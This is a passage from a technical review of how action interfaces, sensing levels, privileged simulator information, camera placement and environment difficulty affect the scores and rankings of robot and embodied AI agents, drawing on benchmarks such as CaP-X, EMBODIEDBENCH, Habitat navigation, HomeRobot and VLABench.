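A low score at S4 could mean that the models program badly or that nobody could do well with such basic primitives. Fu and colleagues tested this with programs written by seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots. They wrote a program for each task and tier, using the same primitives as the models. These programs succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on average, about 56 percentage points more than the best models at S4. The primitives were good enough, so most of the shortfall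 is due to the models.

Unlike the models, the human programmers could run a program, read the errors and revise it until it worked reliably. This took a few hours for lifting or stacking cubes and two to three weeks for inserting the peg or handing an object over. The 88.5% figure estimates what a fixed program can achieve with these primitives, and is weak evidence of how well a person would do on the first try.

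High-level primitives don't guarantee success either. At S2, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stacked the cubes in only 4% of attempts, while the human-written program did so in 73%. One of the model's programs moved the hand above the green cube and opened the gripper without ever having picked up the red one, a planning error that would also have failed with a magic pointer. After reinforcement learning on the task, with the simulator's own positions as input during training, the same model stacked the cubes in 44% of attempts with the same S2 interface.

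### Did the order of the models change?

At S4, closed models consistently beat open ones, and newer models tended to beat older ones. High-level primitives helped all the models, but they helped the weaker and open ones most, because those models often wrote low-level programs that would not run. The gap between strong and weak models therefore narrowed as the primitives became higher-level. In discussing the tiers, Fu and colleagues describe no case of two models swapping ranks.

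This differs from the example of A and B, where one agent plans well but executes poorly and the other does the opposite. A reversal in ranking needs such opposite strengths. In *CaP-X* the models both plan and act by writing code, and a model that orders the steps correctly is probably also better at converting coordinates. An agent with a learned motor policy could combine weak planning with excellent motor skill, so reversals may be more common when researchers compare different kinds of agents.

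An interface that narrows the gaps between models can make their order impossible to detect, even if the true order stays the same. With 100 attempts per model, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is 5 points, so two models must differ by about 14 points on a task before the difference is clearly more than chance. A designer who wants to rank strong models may need the harder interface for this reason alone.

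### When feedback outweighs the primitives

In the M4 tier, an agent has the same low-level primitives and examples as in S3, but can write another program after seeing the result of the last one. It receives each program's printed output and error messages. It also gets a vision-language model's description of the scene at the start and, after each program, of what has changed and whether the task looks complete. The simulator does not reset between programs, so the agent has to recover from any mistakes it has made.

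For one model, Gemini 3 Pro, Fu and colleagues found significantly better performance with low-level primitives and repeated feedback (M4) than with high-level primitives and a single program (S2). In M4, the model could also match its performance with high-level primitives and the same feedback.

The earlier arithmetic suggests why. In several attempts at lifting the cube, the gripper closed but the cube stayed on the table. The agent estimated the cube's height from the depth image, concluded that the grasp had failed, moved the arm out of the way to see better and planned a new grasp. A single program fails at that point unless its author has anticipated the problem. Programs written by people can do worse than an agent for the same reason. On a *BEHAVIOR* task, a simulated robot had to find a radio and pick it up from a table. The human-written program succeeded in 36% of 25 attempts,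 and a fuller version of the M4 agent, which could move to get a better view, succeeded in 56%. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance.

M4 also differs from S2 in more than its lower-level primitives, because it adds usage examples, repeated programs and a description of the scene. Comparing M4 with S3 is a better test of feedback because their primitives and examples match, and Gemini 3 Pro also did significantly better with feedback in that comparison. Single-program and repeated-program averages are harder to compare because Fu and colleagues ran restacking only with repeated programs. They did this because models that wrote a single program without seeing the scene did not check how the cubes were arranged.

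Suppose two laboratories test Gemini 3 Pro on these tasks. One gives it high-level primitives and a single program, and the other gives it low-level primitives and repeated feedback. The second laboratory reports the higher score, even though its interface sounds harder. A reader who knew only the level of the primitives would conclude that the second laboratory had a better model, when it had the same model with more chances to recover. Readers cannot predict even which score will be higher from the level of abstraction unless the reports also include how many programs the agent could write and what it saw between them.

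### What low-level primitives allow

Low-level primitives can also give an agent useful choices that a fixed high-level command would make for it. A grasp planner proposes many ways to hold an object and scores each one, but it doesn't account for the table under the object. Agents in *CaP-X* wrote code that kept only grasps from above, or used the highest-scoring grasp overall if there were none. To find the spill, an agent used one vision model to point at it and another to outline it from that point. If the pointing failed, the agent tried words such as "stain".

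So a simpler interface can limit a capable agent while helping a weaker one. If the effect is strong enough, the capable agent will do better with low-level primitives and the weaker agent with high-level ones. In *CaP-X*, average scores were higher with high-level primitives when agents had a single program, but the M4 result for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that a strong model with feedback loses little or nothing by using low-level ones.

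Fu and colleagues then built a stronger agent, CaP-Agent0, whose comparison with VLAs raises separate questions of fairness. It combines M4's feedback with several candidate programs per turn and a library of nine functions. These functions, taken from successful S3 programs, do jobs such as converting coordinates or selecting a grasp from above. A version that used three different models averaged 68.3% over the seven tasks. It wiped up the spill every time and stacked the cubes in 98% of attempts, but handed an object over in only 20% and never inserted the peg. A single figure for an interface's effect would hide such large differences between tasks.

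The library also makes it harder to say where the interface ends. Fu and colleagues treat it as something the agents discovered, because language models wrote its functions. But the programs came from all the models in the study and from the same seven tasks the researchers then used to test CaP-Agent0. Whoever wrote the library, an agent that receives it starts with more ready-made software than an agent in S3.

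Fu and colleagues recommend judging general-purpose coding agents mainly on low-level primitives, so that success comes from the agent's reasoning and not from a toolkit built for the task. This is a good rule for comparing how well models program robots, but it is less useful for choosing a model to deploy, because a company would give its robot the best primitives it had. When the researchers left out ready-made functions for converting coordinates, models almost always wrote their own and sometimes got them wrong. A low-level ranking would penalize a model for those mistakes even though it might never have to write such code in practice.

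### Benchmarks with separate high-level and low-level tasks

Other researchers have tested the same models with several interfaces but used different tasks for each. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,128 tasks in four environments to test 19 models that take in images and text. In two of the environments, the agent chooses high-level actions. The one based on AI2-THOR offers 171 to 298 commands, such as "find an apple" or "pick up the apple". The one based on Habitat offers 70 skills for moving to furniture and for picking up, placing, opening and closing things.

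The other two environments use low-level actions. For navigation, the agent has eight commands that move it, turn it or tilt its camera by preset amounts. For manipulation, it sets seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Because this was hard for the models, Yang and colleagues divided each position coordinate into 100 steps and each angle into 120, and supplied numbered boxes around the objects and estimates of the objects' positions. A robot could use such help too, but an agent that gets it does less of the work itself than one that works from camera images alone.

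GPT-4o succeeded in 56.3% of the AI2-THOR tasks and 59.0% of the Habitat tasks, but only 28.9% of the manipulation tasks, where it still scored highest of all the models. The tasks changed along with the interface, from household chores to moving objects with a robot arm, so we can't attribute the drop of about half to the interface alone. The score might have fallen further if the agent had used the arm for the household chores, since many involve several objects and some take more than 15 commands.

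The order of the models also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 8 points on the AI2-THOR tasks and by 9 on the Habitat tasks, but scored lower than GPT-4o in manipulation. This looks like the example of A and B, but a change of order between two sets of tasks is weak evidence that the interface caused it. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also changed places between the two high-level environments, where both interfaces consist of named skills. Gemini led by 62.3% to 56.3% in one and trailed by 56.3% to 59.0% in the other. With 300 tasks in each environment, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 4 points, so chance or a different selection of chores could produce such a swap.

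*EMBODIEDBENCH* offers firmer evidence about what each interface tests. Without images, GPT-4o scored 58.0% on the AI2-THOR tasks and 56.0% on the Habitat tasks, almost the same as with them. GPT-4o mini improved from 24.0% to 31.3% on the AI2-THOR tasks. An agent can complete many of these high-level tasks from text alone because the commands name the objects and the simulator reports in words whether an action worked. In the low-level tasks, removing the images cut performance by 40% to 70%. A high-level interface can therefore turn a test of vision and action into something close to a test of reading and planning, on which two models with very different visual abilities could get the same score.

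### Supplied navigation and raw movement

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) looked at navigation more closely in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*. Their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, also runs on AI2-THOR. In most of its tasks, the agent specifies how many metres to move or how many degrees to turn or tilt its view, and the simulator does exactly that. The agent has no command for going straight to an object such as the fridge. Fifteen models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 30 actions in the complex ones.

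In the search task, the agent has to find an object, approach it and place the crosshair at the center of its view on the object. In the interaction task, it has to put an object into or onto a piece of furniture. It moves in the same way but has four extra commands (pick up, put down, open and close), so the simulator still does the grasping. The results for six of the models were as follows.

| Model | Search | Interaction |
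|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.6% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 17.6% | 26.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4V | 3.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 22.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 30.0% |

In a separate planning task, the agent can call a ready-made command to go somewhere, so it only has to decide what to do and in what order. Closed models generally succeeded in more than half of these tasks, while the best of them succeeded in 34.6% of search tasks. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models plan fairly well and that basic skills such as moving and aligning the view hold them back.

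Interaction, however, is a better task than search to compare with planning, because both involve a series of steps on objects, while search requires lining up a crosshair, which planning does not. The best score in interaction was 38.3%, so raw movement probably lowers scores by less than the search results suggest, though still considerably. The tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, the agent had 20 actions in planning and 30 in interaction, but with raw movement it may spend many of its actions just crossing the room.

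GPT-4V and o4-mini also appear to swap places, with o4-mini leading by 14 points in search but trailing by 11 in interaction. Both tasks use the same simulator and movements, so the difference probably comes from what the agent must do at the end. Search requires it to bring the object to the exact centre of its view. At its closest, the object was on average 113 pixels from the centre of GPT-4V's 640-pixel-wide view, compared with 38 pixels for o4-mini. A pickup command in interaction does not require exact centring, so GPT-4V's poor aim lowered its score less there, and the interface hid the weakness.

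These models are now old. The strongest in *EMBODIEDBENCH* were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newest in NativeEmbodied were o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models in *CaP-X* are newer but also have successors. A score of 0% in search does not show what current models can do, and better models may have closed the gap between scores with supplied navigation and scores with raw movement.

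### Planning and manipulation with current models

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including OpenAI's Astra, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its Embodied Agent Arena takes 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and one new benchmark. The arena includes 157 planning tasks, such as household chores and scientific procedures, and 182 manipulation tasks, such as placing and inserting objects. Each model attempted each task once.

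| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Sol | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-397B | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-27B | 19.1% | 11.0% |

The planning and manipulation rankings are similar but far from identical. Among the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, the same model scores higher in both columns in 33, the order reverses in 10, and the models tie in planning in two. Using planning scores to predict which of two models is better at manipulation would therefore give the right answer about three times out of four.

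Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 32 points in planning but trails it by 6 in manipulation. The planning lead is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The manipulation deficit is 11 tasks out of 182, only slightly more than one standard error. Astra's large planning lead clearly doesn't carry over to manipulation, but these results don't establish whether Opus 5.5 is better there.

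Fable and Opus 5.5 are a stronger example of rankings changing with the interface. Fable leads by 15 points in planning and trails by 23 in manipulation, and both differences are much larger than chance would normally produce. A company that chose Fable for its planning score and then used it to control an arm would get about half as many successes on these tasks as with Opus 5.5.

This doesn't establish that a change of interface reversed the order, because the planning and manipulation tasks also differ in their objects, goals and lengths. A model might do well in manipulation because it is better at judging where a peg should go, which would help it with any interface. In the example of A and B, both agents had to put the same mug in the same cupboard, and only the interface changed.

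The interfaces also vary within each column. Huang and colleagues kept the commands, helper functions and success rules of each original source, so a manipulation task may involve direct robot motions or ready-made skills. The number of actions and the timing of new images were not the same in every batch of manipulation runs, so part of a difference between two models could come from these settings.

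The interface seems to matter even within planning. Only eight of the 157 tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from VirtualHome, a household simulator in which the agent gives symbolic commands. For the strongest planners, most of the computation used in failed attempts went to long tasks in which they had to control a body. Again, the two groups of tasks differ in other ways besides their commands.

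Some failures in the Arena were wrong choices, and others were reasonable choices carried out badly. In one case, an agent made a valid placement but chose the outer part of a fixture when the object belonged in its basin. In another, it moved the gripper precisely but failed to grasp the object. A magic pointer would have fixed only the second failure. Researchers could estimate how much Fable would gain from such help by sorting each model's manipulation failures in this way. To measure the gain directly, they would have to rerun Fable and Opus 5.5 on the same manipulation tasks with the simulator doing the grasping.

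## What difference do sensors and privileged information make?

A simulator can handle perception for an agent as well as grasping. It stores the exact position of a mug, even when a kettle hides it, and can pass that position to the agent. A real robot has to work out the position from camera images. Two agents with the same arm and the same commands can therefore face very different tasks, depending on the information the simulator provides.

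### Three levels of sensing

Batra and colleagues described three levels of sensing, from the most abstract to the most realistic.

| Level | What the agent receives in the mug task | What it no longer has to do | Noise the designer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | The position, rotation, identity and shape of the mug and other nearby objects | Recognize and locate objects | Errors in the positions and rotations |
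| Intermediate representations | An image that labels each pixel with its object (segmentation), a map of distances (depth), or both | Cope with lighting and surface appearance, and find where one object ends and the next begins | Errors in depth, and pixels with no label or the wrong one |
| Full simulated perception | Raw readings from colour and depth cameras, and perhaps from touch sensors or microphones | Nothing | Realistic noise in every sensor, and small calibration errors |

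Giving an agent exact object positions lets researchers study planning and control separately from perception. An agent given exact segmentation and depth still has to look for hidden objects and decide where to grip them, but it doesn't have to identify objects or estimate distances from images. Batra and his co-authors accepted both kinds of input as simplifications for focused research, but recommended full perception as the default.

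They asked for noise at all three levels because methods that rely on perfect readings can score well in tests but would fail on a real robot. Suppose a gripper opens to 9 centimetres and the mug is 8 centimetres wide, leaving 5 millimetres on each side. An agent with exact positions can calculate one movement and carry it out without looking again. If the reading is wrong by a centimetre, a finger hits the mug, so an agent tested with noise has to look again as it approaches or recover from a failed grasp. A test without noise can't distinguish agents that have these skills from agents that lack them.

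Calibration errors need a different remedy from random noise. To turn a point in an image into a position in the room, software needs the camera's position and orientation. If the recorded orientation is off by one degree, a mug one metre away appears about 17 millimetres from its true position. Averaging many images reduces random noise but not this error, because every image is wrong in the same direction. The agent could correct for it by watching its own gripper approach the mug.

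### Privileged information in training and at test

Suppose two teams train arm agents for the mug task in a simulator. The first team uses the mug's exact position during training to calculate rewards and show the agent good movements, but its agent gets only camera images in the test. The second team's agent also gets the exact position in the test. In the decision process, the first team has used extra information to find its policy π, while the second has changed the observations O. Only the first agent has to find a mug behind the kettle, so its score can be compared with the scores of other agents tested with the same cameras.

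Batra and colleagues made the same distinction. The experimenter may use the true state for scoring and potentially for training, but the agent must act on its observations. They also wanted to test agents in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, and counted 3D models of those objects as privileged information. If the first team had trained its agent in the test kitchen, the agent could have memorized where the mug stands. To compare two learning methods, experimenters must give both the same information during training, because exact positions can make learning much easier.

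Fu and colleagues used privileged information fairly by giving Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exact positions during reinforcement learning but not in the test. If training had used estimated positions, a perception error could have made a correct program fail, and the model would have learned to avoid writing that program. The model's success in simulation rose from 25% to 80% for lifting a cube and from 30% to 93% for wiping up a spill. On a real arm, in 25 attempts at each task, it rose from 24% to 84% for lifting and from 12% to 76% for stacking. A real arm has no simulator to supply exact positions, so what the model learned must work without them.

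### Navigation with and without position readings

The clearest experiments on privileged information come from an older, simpler task where an agent must reach a point such as "5 metres north and 3 metres west of the start". Early versions gave the agent its exact position and heading at every step. Satellite positioning is too imprecise indoors to provide this information.

In 2020 the organizers of the Habitat navigation challenge removed these readings and added noise to the camera and to the robot's movements. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that one agent's success rate fell from 99.6% under ideal conditions to 0.3% under the new ones. When the researchers kept the noise but gave their own navigation policy its true position, it succeeded in 97% of attempts, so the missing position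 caused most of the drop.

They then replaced the true position with an estimate from visual odometry, which compares successive camera images to work out how far the robot has moved and turned. The software uses this estimate after each step to update the goal's location relative to the robot, so errors accumulate, as they do with step-wise deltas. A heading error of two degrees displaces a goal 10 metres away by 35 centimetres, and the robot has to stop within 36 centimetres of the goal. With estimated positions, the same policy succeeded in 81% of attempts.

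In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of comparison with a better odometry module. All the results below are from tests with camera and movement noise. Gibson and Matterport3D are collections of scanned buildings.

| Agent | Test buildings | True position | Estimated position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gibson | 97% | 81% | 16 points |
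| Partsey and colleagues | Gibson | 99.8% | 96.0% | 3.8 points |
| Partsey and colleagues | Matterport3D | 94.4% | 79.4% | 15.0 points |

Agents scored between 4 and 16 points lower without their true position, so no fixed correction would convert a score with position readings into one without them. The last two rows come from the same agent. Its odometry module was trained only on Gibson buildings and made larger errors in other buildings, while its navigation policy transferred to them much better.

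Giving agents their true positions also hides differences between them. On the Gibson buildings, the two agents are less than 3 points apart with true positions and 15 points apart with estimated ones. A benchmark that supplied true positions would have rated them almost equal, although one was much better at finding its way with a camera.

Odometry alone could account for large differences in score. Partsey and colleagues kept the navigation policy's network fixed while they improved the odometry module, and success rose from 64% to 96%. They trained a larger odometry network on ten times as many examples, added mirrored and reversed copies of the images, and gave the module the movement the robot had just attempted as an input. That input is not privileged, since any robot has access to its own commands.

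Both teams trained their navigation policies with true positions and replaced these with estimates only in the test. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to train a policy without position readings. After 2.5 billion images, that policy scored 15% without noise on a measure that gives less credit for successes with detours. Zhao and colleagues' own agent scored 62% on the same measure with noise and estimated positions. Training with privileged information thus produced a far better agent, even though the test provided no such information.

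### True and detected segmentation

*HomeRobot* (2023) made a similar comparison at the second level of sensing. In its benchmark, a robot has to find an object in a multi-room home, pick it up and put it somewhere else. The paper tested a hand-designed planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Performance dropped substantially when DETIC, a detector that finds objects from their names, replaced the simulator's true segmentation.

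A detector's mistakes can affect an entire attempt. If it misses the mug, the robot may search the rest of the house, and if it labels a bowl as a mug, the robot may carry the bowl to the mug's destination. True segmentation rules out both failures, so a high score with it is weak evidence of how well the robot would do with its own detector.

*HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) describes an agent that came third in the competition based on this benchmark. The team brought its own, more accurate segmentation module, improved the policy for placing objects and added a high-level rule for the robot's behaviour. Together these changes raised overall success by 2.4 points, a sevenfold improvement, which implies a rise from about 0.4% to 2.8%. The team reports this gain for all three changes combined, so it doesn't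 show how much segmentation contributed.

### Oracles and ordinary agents

An oracle is an agent that receives privileged information during a test so that researchers can see what is possible with it. *GEOMIND* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares an oracle with ordinary agents on tabletop tasks that depend on spatial relations. Many use blocks that look alike, so the robot has to pick the second block from the left, or find the same block again after several have changed places. The main test has 48 attempts at each of 20 task variants on a simulated Franka arm.

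| Agent | How it identifies the target | How it moves the arm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | From the simulator's exact state | Script | 99.3% |
| Six modular agents | A vision-language model examines colour images | Script | 4.0–16.9% |
| Six VLAs | From colour images and the robot's own body readings | Motions from the network | 11.3–26.4% |

The 73-point gap between the oracle and the best VLA can't all be credited to better sensing, because the oracle also has a scripted controller, while the VLA has to produce its own movements. The modular agents are a closer comparison because they also use scripts, and the best of them trails the oracle by 82 points. But besides exact positions, the oracle gets help from a program that works out which block the instruction refers to, so it doesn't have to reason about "second from the left" or remember where a block went. An agent given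 only the coordinates of every block would still have to do both.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with π0.5, one of the VLAs. They gave it the target's name and marked the target visually, but kept the policy, tasks and action interface the same. Success rose from 11.3% to 39.2%, so failure to identify the target explains much of the low score.

The remaining failures are harder to interpret because the researchers kept π0.5's gripper in a fixed position and disabled its hand rotation. It could reach a block but not close its fingers around it. It never succeeded in the main test on tasks that required placing one object in a given relation to another. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the action interface, and π0.5 would probably score higher than 39.2% if it knew the target and had a working gripper.

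### Moving or removing a camera

Even agents with no privileged information can differ in where their cameras are. Researchers have tested the effect of camera placement either by changing the camera of a trained policy or by training a new policy for each camera arrangement.

*WARP-VLA* (2026) tested trained policies after moving the camera on the robot's wrist by small, medium and large amounts. π0.5's average success rate fell to 39.2%. VLAs that explicitly use geometry also did much worse after large changes. The tasks were the same, but the policies had learned to act on images from one viewpoint.

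*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) identifies the immediate cause: a VLA may predict a different action when the camera moves, even though the physical scene hasn't changed. It proposes training the policy on several views of the same state and penalizing it for responding differently to them. This is another case where the extra information is used only in training, since the policy still receives a single colour image in the test. The policy did better than those trained without the penalty, including one trained on the same data, and the gain extended to camera positions that were absent from the training pairs.

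Some methods for handling a moved camera need its exact position and angle as input. A simulator can supply these perfectly, but on a real robot they come from calibration and contain errors. *WARP-VLA* proposes a method that does not need them, and reports better results with it. A comparison of the two kinds of method should include calibration errors, or it will overstate how well the methods that need the camera's position and angle would work on a real robot.

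*TAVIS* (2026) took the second approach and retrained policies without wrist cameras. It compares robots whose main camera is fixed with robots that can turn a camera on their head. On a task that involves picking the right object, policies of one type had these success rates:

| Main camera | With wrist cameras | Without wrist cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| On a movable head | 47.9% | 49.0% |

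The wrist cameras seem to have helped the robot with the fixed camera but made no difference to the one with the movable camera, perhaps because a robot that can turn its head can get the missing view that way. The benefit of a sensor can therefore depend on which other sensors the robot has. For a different type of policy, trained on several tasks together, removing the wrist cameras made both arrangements do worse, which narrowed the movable camera's average lead from 8.3 to 5.0 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

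If performance falls sharply when the wrist camera is moved, the policy depends on the old viewpoint, but a policy trained with the new one might do just as well. Retraining shows how useful the sensor is to a policy that can adapt to it. A benchmark that tests already trained VLAs with one camera arrangement therefore favours those trained with a similar one, even if every model receives the same images.

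### When more input makes an agent worse

Extra sensor data helps only if the agent can use it. Fu and colleagues tested this in tiers M1 to M3 of *CaP-X*, where coding agents use the same high-level primitives and write programs repeatedly, but get different feedback.

- M1: the agent receives the program's printed output and error messages.
- M2: it receives the same text and the current camera image.
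- M3: it receives the same text and a written account of the image from a separate vision-language model.

Most models succeeded more often with the text feedback in M1 than when they wrote a single program. Adding the raw image in M2 made the results worse than in M1, although the agent had strictly more information. Turning the images into text in M3 gave better results than M1 or M2. Fu and his co-authors suspect that models have had little training in combining program code with images of a robot at work, but did not test this.

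An agent in M1 can still get visual information, because its programs can call vision tools on the camera images and print the results. The successful agents did this, for example by printing estimated object positions and comparing heights to check whether one cube was on top of another. The image in M2 therefore showed the agent a scene that it could already measure.

Besides changing the format of the information, M3 gives the agent a second opinion on when to stop, because the describer reports whether the task looks complete, as it does in M4. The experiment shows that the written description and this judgement help when combined, but it doesn't separate their effects. Newer models may also handle raw images better.

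The earlier finding that GPT-4o mini did better without images on household tasks is consistent with this, but more input can also help. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version of their odometry module with different cameras. The agent succeeded in 52% of attempts when the module had colour images, 54% with depth and 61% with both. Researchers had believed that adding colour to depth made such agents worse. Zhao and colleagues trained the odometry module separately from the navigation policy, and argue that the two need different features of the images. A ranking of sensors can therefore depend on the software that uses them.

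### Is a segmentation model a sensor or part of the agent?

If the simulator labels every pixel correctly, the labels are privileged information. But a real robot could run a model such as DETIC, which works from the robot's own camera images. Whether the model counts as a sensor or as part of the agent depends on who chooses it and what the benchmark is meant to compare.

Fu and colleagues supplied the same segmentation and pointing models to every coding agent. Models shared in this way can reasonably count as part of the sensor suite, since differences in score come from how the agents use them. In the HomeRobot competition, Kuzma and colleagues chose and improved their own segmentation module. That module was part of the agent, so the ranking compared whole systems, including how well each recognized objects. If the organizers had given everyone true segmentation, the team's improvements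 to the module would not have affected its score.

Giving every agent the same segmentation model can still favor some agents over others. An agent that checks doubtful labels from another angle has a larger advantage over one that trusts every label when the model is poor than when it is perfect. The ranking of two planners could therefore change with the quality of the supplied model, as it could with the size of a magnet sphere.

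An image describer is harder to classify as a sensor because it can do some of the agent's planning. In one of Fu and colleagues' real-robot examples, the instruction was to put a blue cube on a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a stack, with the yellow cube on it and a green cube on top. The describer reported this arrangement and added that the robot would probably need to remove the green cube, move the yellow cube and put the blue cube on it. The coding model therefore received most of the plan before it wrote any code.

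In this example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the description and the program, so one model did all the planning. If a weak coding model received the same description, its success would partly reflect Gemini's planning. A benchmark meant to rank coding models could limit the describing model to what is visible, such as which cube is on top of which. If the describing model may also suggest steps or declare the task complete, the score measures the two models together.

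## Can the difficulty of environments be measured and adjusted for?

Two agents with the same arm, commands and cameras can get very different scores because one works in a tidy kitchen and the other in a crowded one. Applying Batra and colleagues' rule that environments must be similarly challenging therefore requires a measure of difficulty. Researchers could also use this measure to correct scores, much as diving competitions multiply the judges' marks by a dive's degree of difficulty.

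Several methods quantify an environment's difficulty, and some predict average scores fairly well. None provides a correction that works for every agent, because the same change to a room can sharply lower one agent's score without affecting another's.

### What makes a room harder

Three of the five axes that Batra and his co-authors proposed describe the environment. Each covers several settings that a designer can change separately.

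| Axis | Setting | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactability | Moving parts | A mug the agent can only move | Cupboards, drawers or books that open and close |
| Complexity | Number of objects | One mug | Eight mugs, among bowls the agent must leave alone |
| Complexity | Containment | The mug stands in view | The mug is inside a closed cupboard |
| Complexity | Clutter | A clear counter and open floor | A kettle, jars and chairs in the way |
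| Complexity | Ordering | Any order works | The agent has to stack objects in a set order |
| Dynamicity | Changes without the agent | Nothing moves | A fan swings from side to side |
| Dynamicity | Irreversible changes | The mug survives a fall | Plates break if the agent drops them |
| Dynamicity | Disturbances | Objects stay where they are | Wind or vibration shifts them |

How much a setting affects difficulty depends on the action interface. Ten extra jars on the counter give both a pointer agent and an arm agent more objects to tell apart, but the arm agent must also find a path for its hand between the jars.

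Breakable objects can change a ranking. With three tries each under full physics, agent A, the better planner, led agent B, the better grasper, by 74 to 69 when a failed grasp left the mug in place. If half of all failed grasps break the mug, the agents lose many of their second and third tries, and B leads by 62 to 53.

Some newer benchmarks account for changes in the environment separately. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports changes made before an attempt apart from those made during it. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes tests on LIBERO-MAX, in which the robot attempts every scene once with a change and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the change reduces that robot's performance.

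### From known rooms to new ones

A kitchen can also be hard because it is unfamiliar to the agent. Batra and colleagues described a range from weak to strong generalization. At the weak end, the agent knows the objects and rooms from training, and only the arrangement is new. At the strong end, which they recommended as the default, both the objects and the rooms are new.

They also asked researchers to state how much the test overlaps with the agent's training and any built-in knowledge, but left how to quantify that overlap for future work. Quantifying it has since become harder, because developers now train many policies on very large collections of robot data, and it is often unclear which test scenes resemble something in those collections.

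How far a room is from an agent's training environments depends on both the agent and the room, so a difficulty score computed from the room alone will not measure it. For example, a kitchen with blue cupboards is new to an agent trained only in kitchens with white ones, but familiar to an agent trained in both.

### Counting features of the task

The easiest way to measure difficulty is to compute it from the task, without running any agent. In navigation, researchers can divide the length of the shortest walkable route by the straight-line distance to the goal. A goal 5 metres away across an empty room has a ratio of 1. If a wall makes the shortest route 10 metres, the ratio is 2. The ratio depends only on the building's layout and the start and goal positions, unlike path efficiency, which compares the agent's route with the shortest one.

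A high ratio identifies routes on which walking straight towards the goal will fail, but it does not measure anything else that makes navigation hard. For example, the agents that lost access to their true positions scored lower on routes whose ratios had not changed.

Manipulation has no single route to measure, so *VLABench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks for robot arms, combines three counts:

Difficulty = 0.3 × (types of variation ÷ 6) + 0.3 × (sub-steps ÷ 5) + 0.4 × (reasoning steps ÷ 3)

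The six types of variation are different objects of one kind, different kinds of object, distractors, differently worded instructions, different layouts, and different textures or backgrounds. A sub-step is a basic skill such as picking, opening or pouring. A reasoning step is anything that requires inference, such as using common sense or working out what someone wants from a conversation. The numbers of sub-steps and reasoning steps are averages over a benchmark's tasks, and *VLABench* multiplies the result by 100.

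| Benchmark | Types of variation | Sub-steps | Reasoning steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLABench* | 6 | 3.66 | 1.78 | 76.0 |
| CALVIN | 2 | 5.00 | 0 | 40.0 |
| RLBench | 3 | 2.31 | 0 | 28.9 |
| SimplerEnv | 3 | 2.11 | 0 | 27.7 |
| LIBERO | 2 | 2.16 | 0 | 23.0 |

For LIBERO, the calculation is 0.3 × 2 ÷ 6 + 0.3 × 2.16 ÷ 5 = 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23.

*VLABench* set the weights by judgement, without fitting them to any agent's results, and gave reasoning the most because it considered reasoning important for VLAs. *VLABench* is the only benchmark in the table with reasoning steps, which supply up to 40 of the 100 points. CALVIN comes second because of its long tasks, but if only the types of variation counted, it would tie with LIBERO for last place.

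The formula also counts whether something varies, but not by how much. *VLABench* shifts objects by up to 5 centimetres in each direction by default, and a benchmark that moved them by 30 centimetres would earn the same credit for varying its layouts. The formula also doesn't include how precisely the robot has to place an object, how easily the object slips, or what the agent practised in training.

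Adding more of a feature that is expected to make a task harder does not always do so. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, with disturbances at three levels of severity. With the camera shifted, the success rate fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as severity increased. With distractor objects, it rose from 72% to 78.5% to 81.5%. A formula that treated more severe distraction as harder would have ranked the three distractor conditions in the wrong order.

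### Comparing with a reference performer

Researchers can instead measure difficulty by having a reference performer attempt the task. They often rescale an agent's score so that 0 means no better than random behaviour and 1 means as good as the reference, which is usually a person:

normalized score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (reference score − random score)

Subtracting a random policy's score removes the points that a policy can get without skill. Five policies in *LIBERO-Industry* never completed a task, and subtracting the score of an idle robot would have brought their partial scores close to 0.

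Choosing a reference is harder. For two of its tasks, *VLABench* reports the success rates of people steering the simulated arm by remote control and of a script using grasp points that the designers had marked on the objects.

| Reference | Inserting a flower in a vase | Chemistry experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People steering the arm | 82% | 62% |
| Script | 39% | 47% |

The chemistry experiment is harder for people, and inserting a flower is harder for the script. Inserting the flower involves complicated rotations, while the experiment is a long task in which any mistake causes failure. People who could watch the arm may have corrected the rotations more easily than the script did.

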